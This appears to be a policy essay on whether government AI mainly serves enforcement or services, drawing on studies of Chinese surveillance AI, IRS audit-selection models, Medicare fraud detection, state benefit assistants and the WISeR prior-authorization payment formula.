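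### From police contracts to exports

Police contracts also helped the firms. A firm that won its first public security contract after a period of high unrest had produced, within two years, about 10 more software products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have. About half of these were for commercial customers. Firms with such contracts were about three times as likely to begin exporting as firms whose first contract came from another part of government. Police data and money can therefore make a company better at selling to shops and foreign governments. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry.

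Their later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), examines exports of the technology. The economists searched company announcements and news reports and found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 deals, the most of any country, followed by the United States with 215. The study divides importing countries into mature democracies and a group of autocracies and weak democracies.

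| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

When the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it, especially from China. Mature democracies bought about twice as much surveillance AI in total, but they tend to be richer and import more technology of every kind.

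These countries also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest, while their imports of other advanced technologies did not rise. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. The purchases coincided with a wider decline in democratic institutions, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. The study counts private deals as well as government ones because private companies often supply the state. Some of the systems may mainly reduce crime.

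### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration agencies are an obvious place to look for the same pattern in a democracy. Many of the people they pursue cannot vote and would take a risk by complaining, so immigration enforcement fits Eubanks's description of a low rights environment well.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory lists 83 AI uses at Customs and Border Protection and 51 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Nextgov/FCW, the department's law enforcement uses include models that look for anomalies in passports, tools that process tips sent to ICE, software that sorts through smartphone contents, and social media analysis. The department labels 35 of them high-impact. Officials justify three of ICE's facial-recognition services by saying they save staff the time it takes to search for images online by hand.

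The inventory cannot show how much of ICE's AI budget goes to finding people to deport. Homeland Security also uses facial recognition to check identities and to investigate crimes against children, and the people who benefit from those investigations have very little power.

The rapid growth in ICE's AI uses fits the view that AI serves those in power. But finding people is ICE's job, and an agency ordered to find more of them would buy such tools even if its targets were rich and popular. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether ICE avoids using the same tools on people who can fight back, such as large employers who break immigration law.

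### What budgets and measures cannot explain

The power view is most useful where it explains something that budgets and measures do not.

| Fact | Could budgets and measures explain it? | What the power view adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American states flag food aid cases that may contain errors | Yes, because errors will cost states money | Congress decided which kind of error to punish |
| Allegheny County's model relies heavily on records of poor families | Mostly, because those are the records the county has | Officials may tolerate flaws that they would not accept for richer families |
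| ICE nearly doubled its AI uses | Yes, if its workload or budget grew | Many of the people affected cannot vote |
| Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest | Not by revenue or savings | A government that fears protest would want this |
| Autocracies and weak democracies import more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest | Not by general spending on technology | The same motive would apply abroad |

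The first three facts fit both explanations, so they are weak evidence for either. The last two are much better evidence for the power view. A protest reminds officials that people might challenge them, but it does not make facial recognition cheaper or give the police more revenue.

A defender of the measurement theory could reply that Chinese police chiefs probably answer to superiors who want fewer protests. Facial recognition would then improve the number the chiefs are judged on, much as error-flagging software does for an American state. This may well be true, but the people who chose that measure would be the ones who benefit from a quiet population, so it would still make the police serve those in power.

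The power view is weaker at explaining the ordinary science and office work that makes up most of the American inventory, because that work doesn't control anyone. One could reasonably reply that a few enforcement tools matter more than hundreds of drafting assistants, but that limits the claim to the most consequential uses of AI.

Food aid could provide a cleaner test in a democracy if Congress made wrongful denials expensive for states too. The measurement theory predicts that states would then buy AI to find those mistakes. The power view predicts that Congress will not do this, or that states will find ways to avoid the cost, because the people refused have so little influence. Congress ended the old bonuses for avoiding wrongful denials, which slightly supports the power view, although its members may just have wanted to save the money.

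## The view that enforcement and cost control are good uses of AI

Agencies may also aim AI at fraud and error because catching them is worth doing. Danny Werfel, who ran the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, from 2023 to 2025, represents this view well because he defended enforcement while admitting that his agency had been checking the wrong people. Tax is also the best place to test the view because the IRS audits some returns at random, which lets it estimate what its other audits miss.

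### The defenders' case

The IRS told the Senate Finance Committee that the tax gap, the difference between the tax Americans owe and the tax they pay, was a projected $540 billion a year for 2017 to 2019 (Werfel, 2023). That is more than five times what the food aid programme SNAP paid out in 2025. Defenders of using AI for enforcement and cost control say such losses always fall on honest taxpayers or the people public programmes exist to help. Even the Beeck Center, which wants governments to put more AI into services, agrees that money lost to fraud cannot be spent on anything else.

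Defenders also say that agencies can spread checks fairly. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that the top 10% of earners may owe more than 60% of all unpaid tax, so an agency that focused on the largest sources of unpaid tax would mostly check well-off people. Equitable Growth's *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS* uses this kind of evidence to oppose a $10 billion cut to the IRS's enforcement budget.

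In an interview with Money (2026), Werfel also argued for visible enforcement, comparing auditors to highway patrols and saying that tax cheats may grow bolder when they believe fewer officers are watching. (He now advises a company that sells AI tax preparation.) A programme with a reputation for accuracy is probably also easier to defend in Congress, where members regularly ask about overpaid tax credits. This part of the case is the hardest to test, and unfair checks can have the opposite effect. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) warns that lopsided audits make Black Americans less willing to deal with the IRS.

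### What a dollar spent on audits brings in

Boning and colleagues measured the returns to about 710,000 in-person audits of tax returns for 2010 to 2014, using internal IRS accounts to work out the full cost of an audit. The examiner's time cost $1,097 on average, but the full cost was $6,418, including training, managers, buildings, computers, appeals and debt collection. The average audit brought in $14,283, about 44% of it only after collection staff had pursued the debt. After adjusting for the delay before the money came in, each dollar spent returned $2.17.

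| Taxpayer's income | Return on $1 spent on the average audit | Return on $1 spent on extra audits | The same, with extra tax paid in later years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom half | $0.96 | $1.31 | About $5 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $2.18 | $2.99 | $12.48 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | $3.20 | $4.35 | $18.20, if deterrence works equally well here |
| Top 0.1% | $6.29 | $8.63 | $36.00, if deterrence works equally well here |

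The IRS could probably have restored the audits it cut in the early 2010s without lowering the average revenue they brought in per dollar of examiners' wages. It audited 0.92% of tax returns for 2010 but only 0.56% for 2014. If it had dropped its worst audits first, that average should have risen, but the economists found that revenue stayed at about 11 times wages throughout. Extra audits also cost less than the average audit, because about 27% of the total cost is for things like headquarters that would not grow.

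To measure deterrence, the economists compared people whom the IRS had audited at random with similar people whom it had not, and followed both groups for up to 14 years. The audited group paid about $300 more tax each year. The total, discounted to its value at the time of the audit, was $3,258, on top of the $1,026 that the random audit itself raised. For the 90th to 99th percentile, the full return is therefore

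$2.99 × (1 + 3,258 ÷ 1,026) = $12.48

An earlier study by other economists found that audits made the top fifth of earners pay less tax afterwards. Boning and colleagues traced that result to a flaw in the comparison. People often have an unusually high income for a year and then drop back, and the earlier method counted part of this drop as an effect of the audit.

The study's estimates for the top 1% are too noisy to rule out that audits reduce what this group pays later, so the last two figures in the table are conditional. But the study may also understate the total, because it leaves out any effect on people who hear about an audit and decide to be honest.

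Audits also take up taxpayers' time and cause them stress. When the economists counted this burden along with the tax itself, raising a dollar of net revenue cost people in the bottom half of earners $1.40 and people in the 90th to 99th percentile $1.13. This is strong evidence for auditing high earners. It isn't directly about AI, but it shows how much the choice of whom to audit matters.

### The number a model predicts

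The choice of what a model predicts matters a great deal in tax audits, as two invented taxpayers show.

| | Waiter | Landlord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an error | 90% | 40% |
| Tax owed if there is an error | $800 | $50,000 |
| Expected unpaid tax | $720 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $25, by mail | $2,000, in person |
| Expected unpaid tax per $1 spent | $29 | $10 |

The agency audits the waiter if its model predicts the chance of an error, and the landlord if its model predicts the dollars owed. If it divides those dollars by the cost of each audit, it chooses the waiter again.

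Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested these options on about 72,000 tax returns for 2010 to 2014. The IRS had chosen the returns at random and checked them almost line by line, so the researchers knew how much tax each person really owed. They simulated auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers whom each method ranked highest, or about 1.1 million people a year, and counted an error only if it exceeded $200.

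| How the simulation chose people | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that found no error | Cost of examiners' time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older statistical method, similar to the one the IRS has used | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Machine learning, predicting the chance of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Machine learning, predicting the dollars owed | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
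| Perfect knowledge of who owed most | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The model that predicted the chance of an error was rarely wrong, but it found half as much money as the older method and selected no one in the top fifth of earners. Many low and middle earners make small mistakes that are easy to predict, while the finances of the rich are harder to assess. When the researchers had the model predict the dollar amount instead, audits shifted sharply toward high earners and the tax found more than tripled.

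After the change, about 260,000 people a year would go through an audit that found nothing, compared with about 40,000 under the model that predicted errors. A defender of enforcement has to argue that the extra $7 billion justifies this, which is easier when most of the extra people are well off.

Limiting the audit budget also changes who gets audited. The most expensive audits in the simulation cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest. When Black and colleagues replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million, and chose the audits that found the most tax per dollar, almost all the audits fell on low earners.

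This seems to contradict Boning and colleagues, who found the best returns at the top. The results differ mainly because they left out mail audits, which are very cheap and go mostly to people with low incomes. The simulation also counted only examiners' time, ignored deterrence, and combined the errors found in thorough random audits with the cost of quick letters, so it probably overstates the return on mail audits. An agency that wants a quick return on a small budget can still easily persuade itself to audit the poor.

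### Which errors the agency looks for

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the choice of target also affects which racial groups the IRS audits. They studied 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

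Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the income of low and moderate earners. Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for the credit but faced 43% of its audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*. The IRS chose these audits mainly by looking for overclaimed credits. The researchers simulated that policy, then had a model look for all unpaid tax instead, keeping the total number of audits the same.

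| How audits of credit claimants are chosen | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulated model predicting overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulated model predicting all unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The claimants who owe the most typically have substantial business income and hide enough of it to appear to qualify for the credit. They are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often make mistakes about which children they may claim. The rules probably contribute to this, because an unmarried partner usually cannot claim a child who is related only to the other partner, even when both support the child.

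The racial gap depended on whether the simulated model predicted overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax. The model for overclaimed credits predicted their size in dollars, but Elzayn and colleagues found evidence that predicting the size of an overclaim, rather than its likelihood, did not drive the gap.

Poor data widened the racial gap in audits. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits, it would still have audited Black claimants more often, by 1.08 percentage points. Under the simulated model, the gap was 1.75 points. One likely reason for the difference is that birth records, which the IRS uses to check family relationships, more often lack the father's details for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

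Looking for all unpaid tax would have raised the share of audits that involved substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing a claimant with such income cost the IRS about $370 in examiners' time, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra tax would have far exceeded the extra cost, but the agency would have needed more money and more skilled staff at the start.

No law required the IRS to put credits first in its audits. The Treasury committee blames pressure from inspectors and Congress, who pushed for more audits of people claiming the credit after official reports on improper payments highlighted it. The measurement theory would also explain it this way, since a published error figure for a programme for low earners drew more attention than a much larger sum of unpaid tax.

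### What the IRS changed

Werfel's IRS accepted the main findings. It promised to substantially reduce mail audits of several credits starting in fiscal year 2024, changed how its risk scores treat information about where children live, and began testing two other ways to choose cases. It also shifted enforcement toward high earners, large companies and complex partnerships, and used AI to help choose 75 of the largest partnerships to examine. A year later, the committee called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they were closing the gap.

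GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS had 126 active AI uses by June 2025, up from 10 in its first inventory in 2022. Of these, 59 were for internal efficiency, 43 for tax compliance and fraud, and 24 for services to taxpayers. Only 18 of the 43 compliance uses were in operation. In most of them, a model gives a return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides what to do. The public cannot see much of this, because 65 of the 126 uses were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. GAO also found tools for building criminal cases that the IRS had left out of its inventory.

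The IRS has lost many of the employees who act on the scores. It opened 205,000 audits in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 335,000 the year before and more than a million in 2017, Money reports. Werfel says enforcement revenue fell by about 5%. One official told GAO that the IRS might stop using a model that ranks returns for audit because there might be no staff left to do the audits.

The IRS's leaders hope that AI will make up for some of the staff it has lost. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the agency cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that headcount has barely recovered despite more than 4,000 new hires. The IRS has paid Palantir $1.8 million to test three models for choosing cases. FindLaw describes the Palantir tool as a way to find the "highest-value" audits. That could mean audits of the cases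 with the most unpaid tax or those that bring in the most tax per hour of staff time, and an agency short of auditors will be tempted to favor the second.

In November 2026, an IRS official said the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, after other models have flagged a return, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). The IRS now treats any AI that influences who gets an audit as high-impact, so stricter rules apply. Practice seems to lag behind the policy, since *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency has not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

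### Medicare's billions

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, checks payments on a much larger scale. The Beeck Center reports that the agency running Medicare has a programme-integrity centre with about 250 AI models and 500 staff, which helps review 4 to 5 million claims a day. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day per employee, so staff can look only at the few that software picks out.

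In June 2025, the Justice Department announced that AI-assisted enforcement had helped to stop more than $14.6 billion of alleged health-care fraud. The word "alleged" matters, because a fraud case can produce several very different totals:

- The alleged amount is what investigators think the fraudsters tried to obtain, and it can include bills that the insurer never paid.
- The charged amount is what prosecutors put in an indictment and then have to prove.
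- The recovered amount is the money that the government gets back.

The Beeck Center gives only the alleged total, which doesn't show whether the enforcement paid for itself or how much investigators would have found without AI. The tax studies also differ in what they count. Boning and colleagues counted money that the IRS collected, whereas Black and colleagues counted tax that an audit would find, some of which the IRS would never receive.

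Still, the defence of enforcement is plausible here. Someone who bills Medicare for treatment that never happened takes money meant for patients, and stopping a false bill before payment is much easier than recovering the money later. The number of honest doctors the models delay would also matter, and the $14.6 billion figure does not measure it.

### When checking helps most people

An agency needs to know how accurately it chooses its targets, and the IRS has an unusual advantage because its random audits reveal errors by people its models would never have flagged. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), suggested that the agency could also use audit results to improve its selection models. This would help, but ordinary audits mostly cover the kinds of people the IRS already suspects, so a model that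 learned only from their results could keep missing the same evaders for years.

Mistakes also have to be easy to correct. The IRS often holds back a refund until an audit ends, and a low-income family may need that money for rent or car repairs. If the taxpayer does not reply to an audit letter, the agency generally rejects the claim. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit in which up to 75% of claimants lost because they did not reply, never received the letter or sent too little evidence. Some were probably entitled to the money, and these wrongful denials would appear as successes in the IRS's figures. Governments have made similar mistakes in welfare-debt scandals, demanding money that people did not owe.

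In 2023, IRS officials proposed the better approach of helping people find errors before they file. A model could detect a doubtful claim and prompt the taxpayer to check it while they are still filling in the form. This would protect public money without freezing anyone's refund, and would make an enforcement tool more like a service.

Agencies should also pursue the largest losses first, which means paying for experienced auditors and accepting more audits that find nothing. The IRS did not do this in the years the researchers studied. In 2014, it audited the lowest earners more often than any other group except people who reported nearly $1 million in income. The defenders are right that enforcement can benefit most people, but their argument is a better account of how a tax agency should use AI than of how the IRS used it.

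## The view that the pattern will change as AI gets cheaper and better

Some people think that enforcement got AI first because its data was ready, and that services will catch up as newer models need less data preparation. The IRS can train a model on thousands of tax returns that auditors have already checked. Few offices that help people have anything similar. Nobody records which families would have qualified for food aid if they had applied, and good advice to a confused pensioner can depend on details that no form asks for.

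### Data explains more than caution does

The OECD gives several reasons for the uneven spread of AI. Justice and policing tend to have fuller and more structured data than other fields, and they handle large numbers of similar tasks. Courts in many countries also have growing caseloads and too few staff, so administrators look for ways to clear backlogs. Tax offices also have plenty of data, but strict rules limit who can see and share it.

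The other half of the argument, that services need careful testing because mistakes hurt people, is weaker. The OECD advises governments to start with uses that have high benefits and low risks, and policing is one of the riskiest places to use AI. If caution decided the order, police would have been among the last to use it. But the FBI's 2025 inventory listed nine high-impact uses, including biometric matching and vehicle tracking, and Hansen reports that the required impact assessment had not been completed for any of them.

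Newer language models reduce the advantage of having good records. The British letter scanner, for example, works from a list of themes, so it does not need thousands of letters that staff have already sorted. A benefits office could use a similar model to explain its rules without first collecting years of outcomes.

### Why catching up could be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions absorb AI much more slowly than researchers improve it. Someone has to turn a new method into a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where errors are dangerous.

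They also describe their earlier review of about 50 systems, such as those that estimate criminal risk, that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, so the head start of these tools is weak evidence of what agencies will do with modern AI. But the simplicity of the methods is also a problem for the early-stage view, because agencies could have used equally simple ones to look for people who were missing out on benefits.

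American federal agencies seem to be at an early stage of adopting AI. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of their AI uses with a known status are at the pilot stage or earlier. Some of these are research projects that may never become working systems. Technologists told Brookings that a risk-averse culture slows them down, and those who had expanded a pilot stressed how important it was to have a supervisor who gave them room to experiment. Fewer than 3% of the government's technical job adverts since 2016 mention AI skills.

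Contractors are involved in 72% of the deployed uses whose origin is on record, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building more of their newer projects themselves, or that they may be able to make a prototype but need a vendor to finish it. If the second explanation is right, the service tools that reach the public will mostly be ones that vendors can sell at a profit.

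Most of the Justice Department's unfinished AI projects are for administration and IT. If they succeed, enforcement will probably make up a smaller share of the department's deployed uses and office tools a larger one, though the public might notice little difference.

### What a lower price can change

Cheaper AI helps some services more than others. For example, a hypothetical benefits agency buys a tool only if it improves the agency's budget.

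| Tool | Yearly effect on the agency's budget, before the tool's cost | Yearly cost now | Yearly cost later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag suspicious claims | +$5 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Answer claimants' questions | +$1 million, from fewer phone calls | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Find eligible people who never applied | −$10 million, from paying more benefits | $3 million | $0.5 million |

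The agency buys only the first tool now. It will buy the second when the price falls, as the early-stage view predicts, but it would not buy the third even if it were free.

### Did AI speed up Wisconsin's licences?

The Beeck Center credits AI with the faster licensing in Wisconsin. The improvement was real, but AI probably had little to do with it.

Wisconsin's Department of Safety and Professional Services issued 60,696 new licences in 2023, up from 44,047 in 2022, according to Insight on Business' *State issued record number of professional licenses in 2023*. An audit found that the average time to get a health licence fell by 52% in fiscal year 2023. The department had moved health licences to an online system in May 2022 and used emergency federal money to hire temporary staff. Its officials credited the technology, the staff and better procedures.

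DSPS did have some AI. *DSPS Announces Partnership with Google Cloud, MTX to Modernize Occupational Licensing Operations* (2021) describes a tool that would automate certain data entry tasks. Route Fifty's *Wisconsin speeds up licensing amid shift to cloud platform* (2025) credits both AI and the online system for letting nursing students book their exams before staff have checked all their paperwork. But colleges now confirm graduations directly in the system, which saves a lot of time and doesn't require AI.

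DSPS began processing licence applications automatically only in June 2025, according to its *Biennial Report FY 2023-2025* (2025). The report gives a total of 1,399 licences processed this way, compared with about 109,000 issued over the two years to June 2025. The automation began too late to explain the 2023 increase.

The estimate of $54 million in extra wages has also changed meaning. Dan Hereth, the head of DSPS, first gave it for the increase in licences during the 2023 fiscal year, which ended that June. In *Governor Evers’ 2025-27 Budget Promotes Safety, Strong Workforce* (2025), he applied it to "2023 alone" while asking the legislature for about $2 million for staff. Route Fifty and the Beeck Center then linked it to the increase over 2023 and 2024 together. None of these accounts explains the calculation, but the calendar-year counts allow a rough check:

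$54 million ÷ (60,696 − 44,047) ≈ $3,240 per extra licence

This is about three weeks' pay for someone earning $1,100 a week, so the total is plausible if each extra licence let someone start work three weeks sooner. But the audit also found that demand rose by 60% over three fiscal years. Many of the extra licences probably went to people who would not have applied earlier, and faster processing did not create all of their wages.

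Staff cuts in 2025 took the call centre from 28 staff in June to 12 in July, and DSPS said in August that callers were waiting longer. The licensing teams also lost many temporary staff, but DSPS reported in December that it had approved nearly 55,000 new licences that year, about 1,000 more than in 2024. The online system, perhaps helped by the new automation, seems to have made up for many of the lost staff.

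### Maryland and the food-aid caseworkers

In November 2025, Maryland announced a broader plan in which an assistant built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would help residents apply for food aid, health coverage and cash assistance. Anthropic says it would also point people to other programmes they might qualify for, which would make it one of the few tools that could raise take-up. According to the Maryland Governor's Office, residents could also use it to update their details and track applications. Caseworkers would use Claude to check documents, since the state processes more than 150,000 of them by hand each month.

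The Diamondback (2025), a student newspaper at the University of Maryland, noted that the state gave no specific targets or timelines. Anthropic says an earlier Claude chatbot for a summer food benefit that reaches more than 600,000 people reduced calls to the state's call centre, but it does not say by how much.

Maryland has better numbers for two online forms that the state does not describe as AI. One checks whether a person might qualify for several programmes, and the other lets people apply for them together. In *Modernizing Benefit Access*, the Maryland Governor's Office reports 236,000 completed checks and 248,000 submitted applications by the end of 2025. It estimates that the single application saved users 165,000 hours, or about 40 minutes per application. In a survey of more than 3,600 users, 65% found it easy to use. These results are a useful baseline, because the assistant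 should be judged on whether it helps people more than a well-designed form does.

In May 2026, Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced a pilot of the SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses Claude to answer caseworkers' questions about food-aid cases from federal, state and county rules. It plans to add tools later that review documents and write clearer letters to recipients. The announcement included no results. The tool could help eligible families get an answer sooner, but accurate answers would also lower a state's payment error rate, so states that buy it may be responding to the new penalties.

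Other states are trying similar tools. Pennsylvania is expanding one that checks whether people's documents are legible as they apply for benefits, according to Code for America's second annual survey of state AI use (2026). That could stop a blurry payslip from delaying someone's food aid. The survey also finds that states are at an early stage in measuring the impact of AI.

New benefit rules will make AI's effects hard to measure. CBS News' *More than 35k Marylanders lost SNAP benefits under federal changes* reports losses since new federal rules began in November 2025. *Code for America and State of Maryland Partner to Streamline Medicaid Eligibility* (Wolf, 2026) reports that from January 2027, states must also check many adults' Medicaid eligibility twice a year and verify more of their work. So a good AI assistant could help thousands of people even as enrolment falls.

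### People now bring their own AI

People can use AI without waiting for an agency to offer it. They can ask a chatbot what they qualify for, have it explain a refusal and get it to draft an appeal. That could expose wrongful denials that institutions would otherwise miss.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, studied what happens when many people do this at once. They define "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. They looked for cases in 12 countries and counted a service only if AI could plausibly make the request easier, demand had changed in a way consistent with AI use, and an official or reputable source attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three conditions, and government officials attributed the change to AI in 58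 of those.

In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants there now challenge refusals more often when a lot of money is at stake, but there is no evidence that their chances of winning have improved.

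The study cannot show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and officials can spot a long AI-written letter more easily than an online form filled in with AI help. The strain so far is moderate. Governments introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, made it harder to submit requests in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13.

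Schmitz and colleagues worry most about governments making it harder to apply, because fees, limits and in-person appointments are the quickest ways to stop a surge in applications. These measures deter poorer people and those who struggle with technology more than others. Many governments also set benefit budgets on the assumption that some eligible people will not claim. If AI helped most of them to apply, a government might reduce payments or narrow eligibility instead of increasing the budget.

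### The forecast that institutions will need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the opposite forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states and companies serve people partly because they depend on those people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does more of the work, institutions lose some of their reason to keep people educated, healthy and content, even if nobody intends harm. People would also find it harder to push back, because strikes and refusals to cooperate have less effect when machines can do the job.

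Some of the Chinese evidence fits this forecast, since police there hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition. A police force that needs fewer people is less vulnerable to officers refusing orders. Countries that live on oil revenue are a loose precedent. Many political scientists think their governments are less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens.

The main reason to doubt the forecast for democracies is that people can vote. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on work, but governments still spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A government could also tax companies that profit from AI and spend the money on public services. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic, cultural and political influence support one another, so people who lose their economic importance may find it harder to use their votes well. That seems plausible over decades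 but much less certain over the next few years.

### How to tell the forecasts apart

The cases that best show whether the pattern has changed are those in which helping people costs the institution money. Better chatbots would not show this, because an agency that cares only about its costs would want them too.

| What to measure | If services are catching up | If institutions have less reason to serve people |
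| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of today's pilots reach full use | Service tools do so about as often as enforcement tools | Enforcement and office tools do so much more often |
| AI that finds wrongful denials and unclaimed benefits | Spreads as it gets cheaper, without new rewards | Stays rare even when it is very cheap |
| Responses to surges in applications | Simpler forms and more capacity | Fees, limits and narrower eligibility |
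| Services in places where taxes on work bring in a falling share of revenue | Stay as good as elsewhere | Get worse than elsewhere |

The American inventory could provide the data for the first row within two or three years if agencies gave each use a permanent identifier. Many agencies do not, and Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025. For the second row, researchers could compare the share of eligible people who receive benefits before and after states introduce an assistant like Maryland's. Total enrolment would be a less reliable measure because the new federal rules will also affect it.

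The last row will take longest to test. Governments still rely heavily on taxes from workers, so several good years for public services would be weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If the numbers in the second row fell while the tools got cheaper, that would be an earlier warning, though the measurement theory also predicts such a fall.

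## Paying vendors a share of the savings: Medicare's prior authorization pilot

Since January 2026, six technology companies have earned a share of what Medicare saves when they deny a request for treatment, and nothing when they approve one. If payment terms decide what AI is used for, these companies should use it mainly to find reasons to deny requests. The terms do make many wrongful denials profitable, especially for expensive procedures, but not all the companies have behaved as this would predict.

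The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls the pilot WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company in each state. It applies only to Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and has rarely required them to get approval first. Private Medicare Advantage plans, which many older Americans choose instead, use prior authorization widely.

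A doctor in a pilot state can send the company a request before treating the patient. If the doctor treats the patient without sending one, the company checks the medical records before Medicare pays the bill. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician has to review every denial.

### The treatments CMS chose

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists treatments including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion, cement injections for broken vertebrae, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS looked for treatments that had published coverage rules, that other insurers already checked in advance, and that patients could safely wait for. It excluded emergency care, inpatient-only care, and repeated or linked treatments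 such as weekly physiotherapy and cancer care.

CMS also wanted treatments that cost more than the review and that doctors bill often enough to produce savings. It favoured some because software could approve them with little manual work. Several had appeared in fraud investigations or in research on low-value care, which helps patients little or does them more harm than good.

These are sensible choices for a trial, but the amount at stake is smaller than CMS's main figure implies. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up 25% of American health spending. It also cites MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare and estimates that Original Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Total Medicare spending, including the private plans, is about $1 trillion a year. MedPAC's estimate is a better guide to what prior authorization could save, although it isn't meant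 to include fraud.

An internal plan from June 2025, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing CMS, names air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions to the list. These services are much more urgent than those in the first batch.

### What a company earns for one denial

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

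The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when it approved the same treatment. It includes most other items on the same day's bill and leaves out the patient's share. CMS has to use an average because there is no bill for a treatment that has not happened. When the doctor treats first and the company then denies the claim, CMS uses the actual bill.

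The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the share of claims for that treatment in that state that Medicare's ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score on measures such as accuracy and speed.

Suppose Medicare usually pays $1,000 for a treatment and used to deny 3% of the claims for it. The $1,000 is made up, and the 3% comes from CMS's example.

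| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Spending that CMS assumes the denial averted | $1,000.00 |
| After the 3% discount | $970.00 |
| The company's 25% | $242.50 |
| With a quality multiplier of 95% | $230.38 |
| With a quality multiplier of 90% | $218.25 |

A company in the top quality band keeps the full $242.50. The formula counts the whole benchmark as savings, even though a patient who cannot get an injection may instead have surgery or take more painkillers at Medicare's expense. CMS says it may track such substitutes when it assesses quality, but it does not subtract their cost from the payment.

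The formula also pays the same amount whatever the reason for the denial. If the doctor does not try again, a company can earn the $242.50 whether it denied the request because the treatment was unnecessary or because the paperwork had technical errors.

### The safeguards

CMS argues that this design discourages improper denials, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the protections. A licensed clinician must confirm that a request fails Medicare's rules before the company denies it. The doctor can resubmit the request as many times as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician, and the company bears the cost of each new review. If the company approves a resubmission within 120 days, it earns nothing for the original denial. If Medicare pays the claim after an appeal, CMS withholds the company's payment or takes it back.

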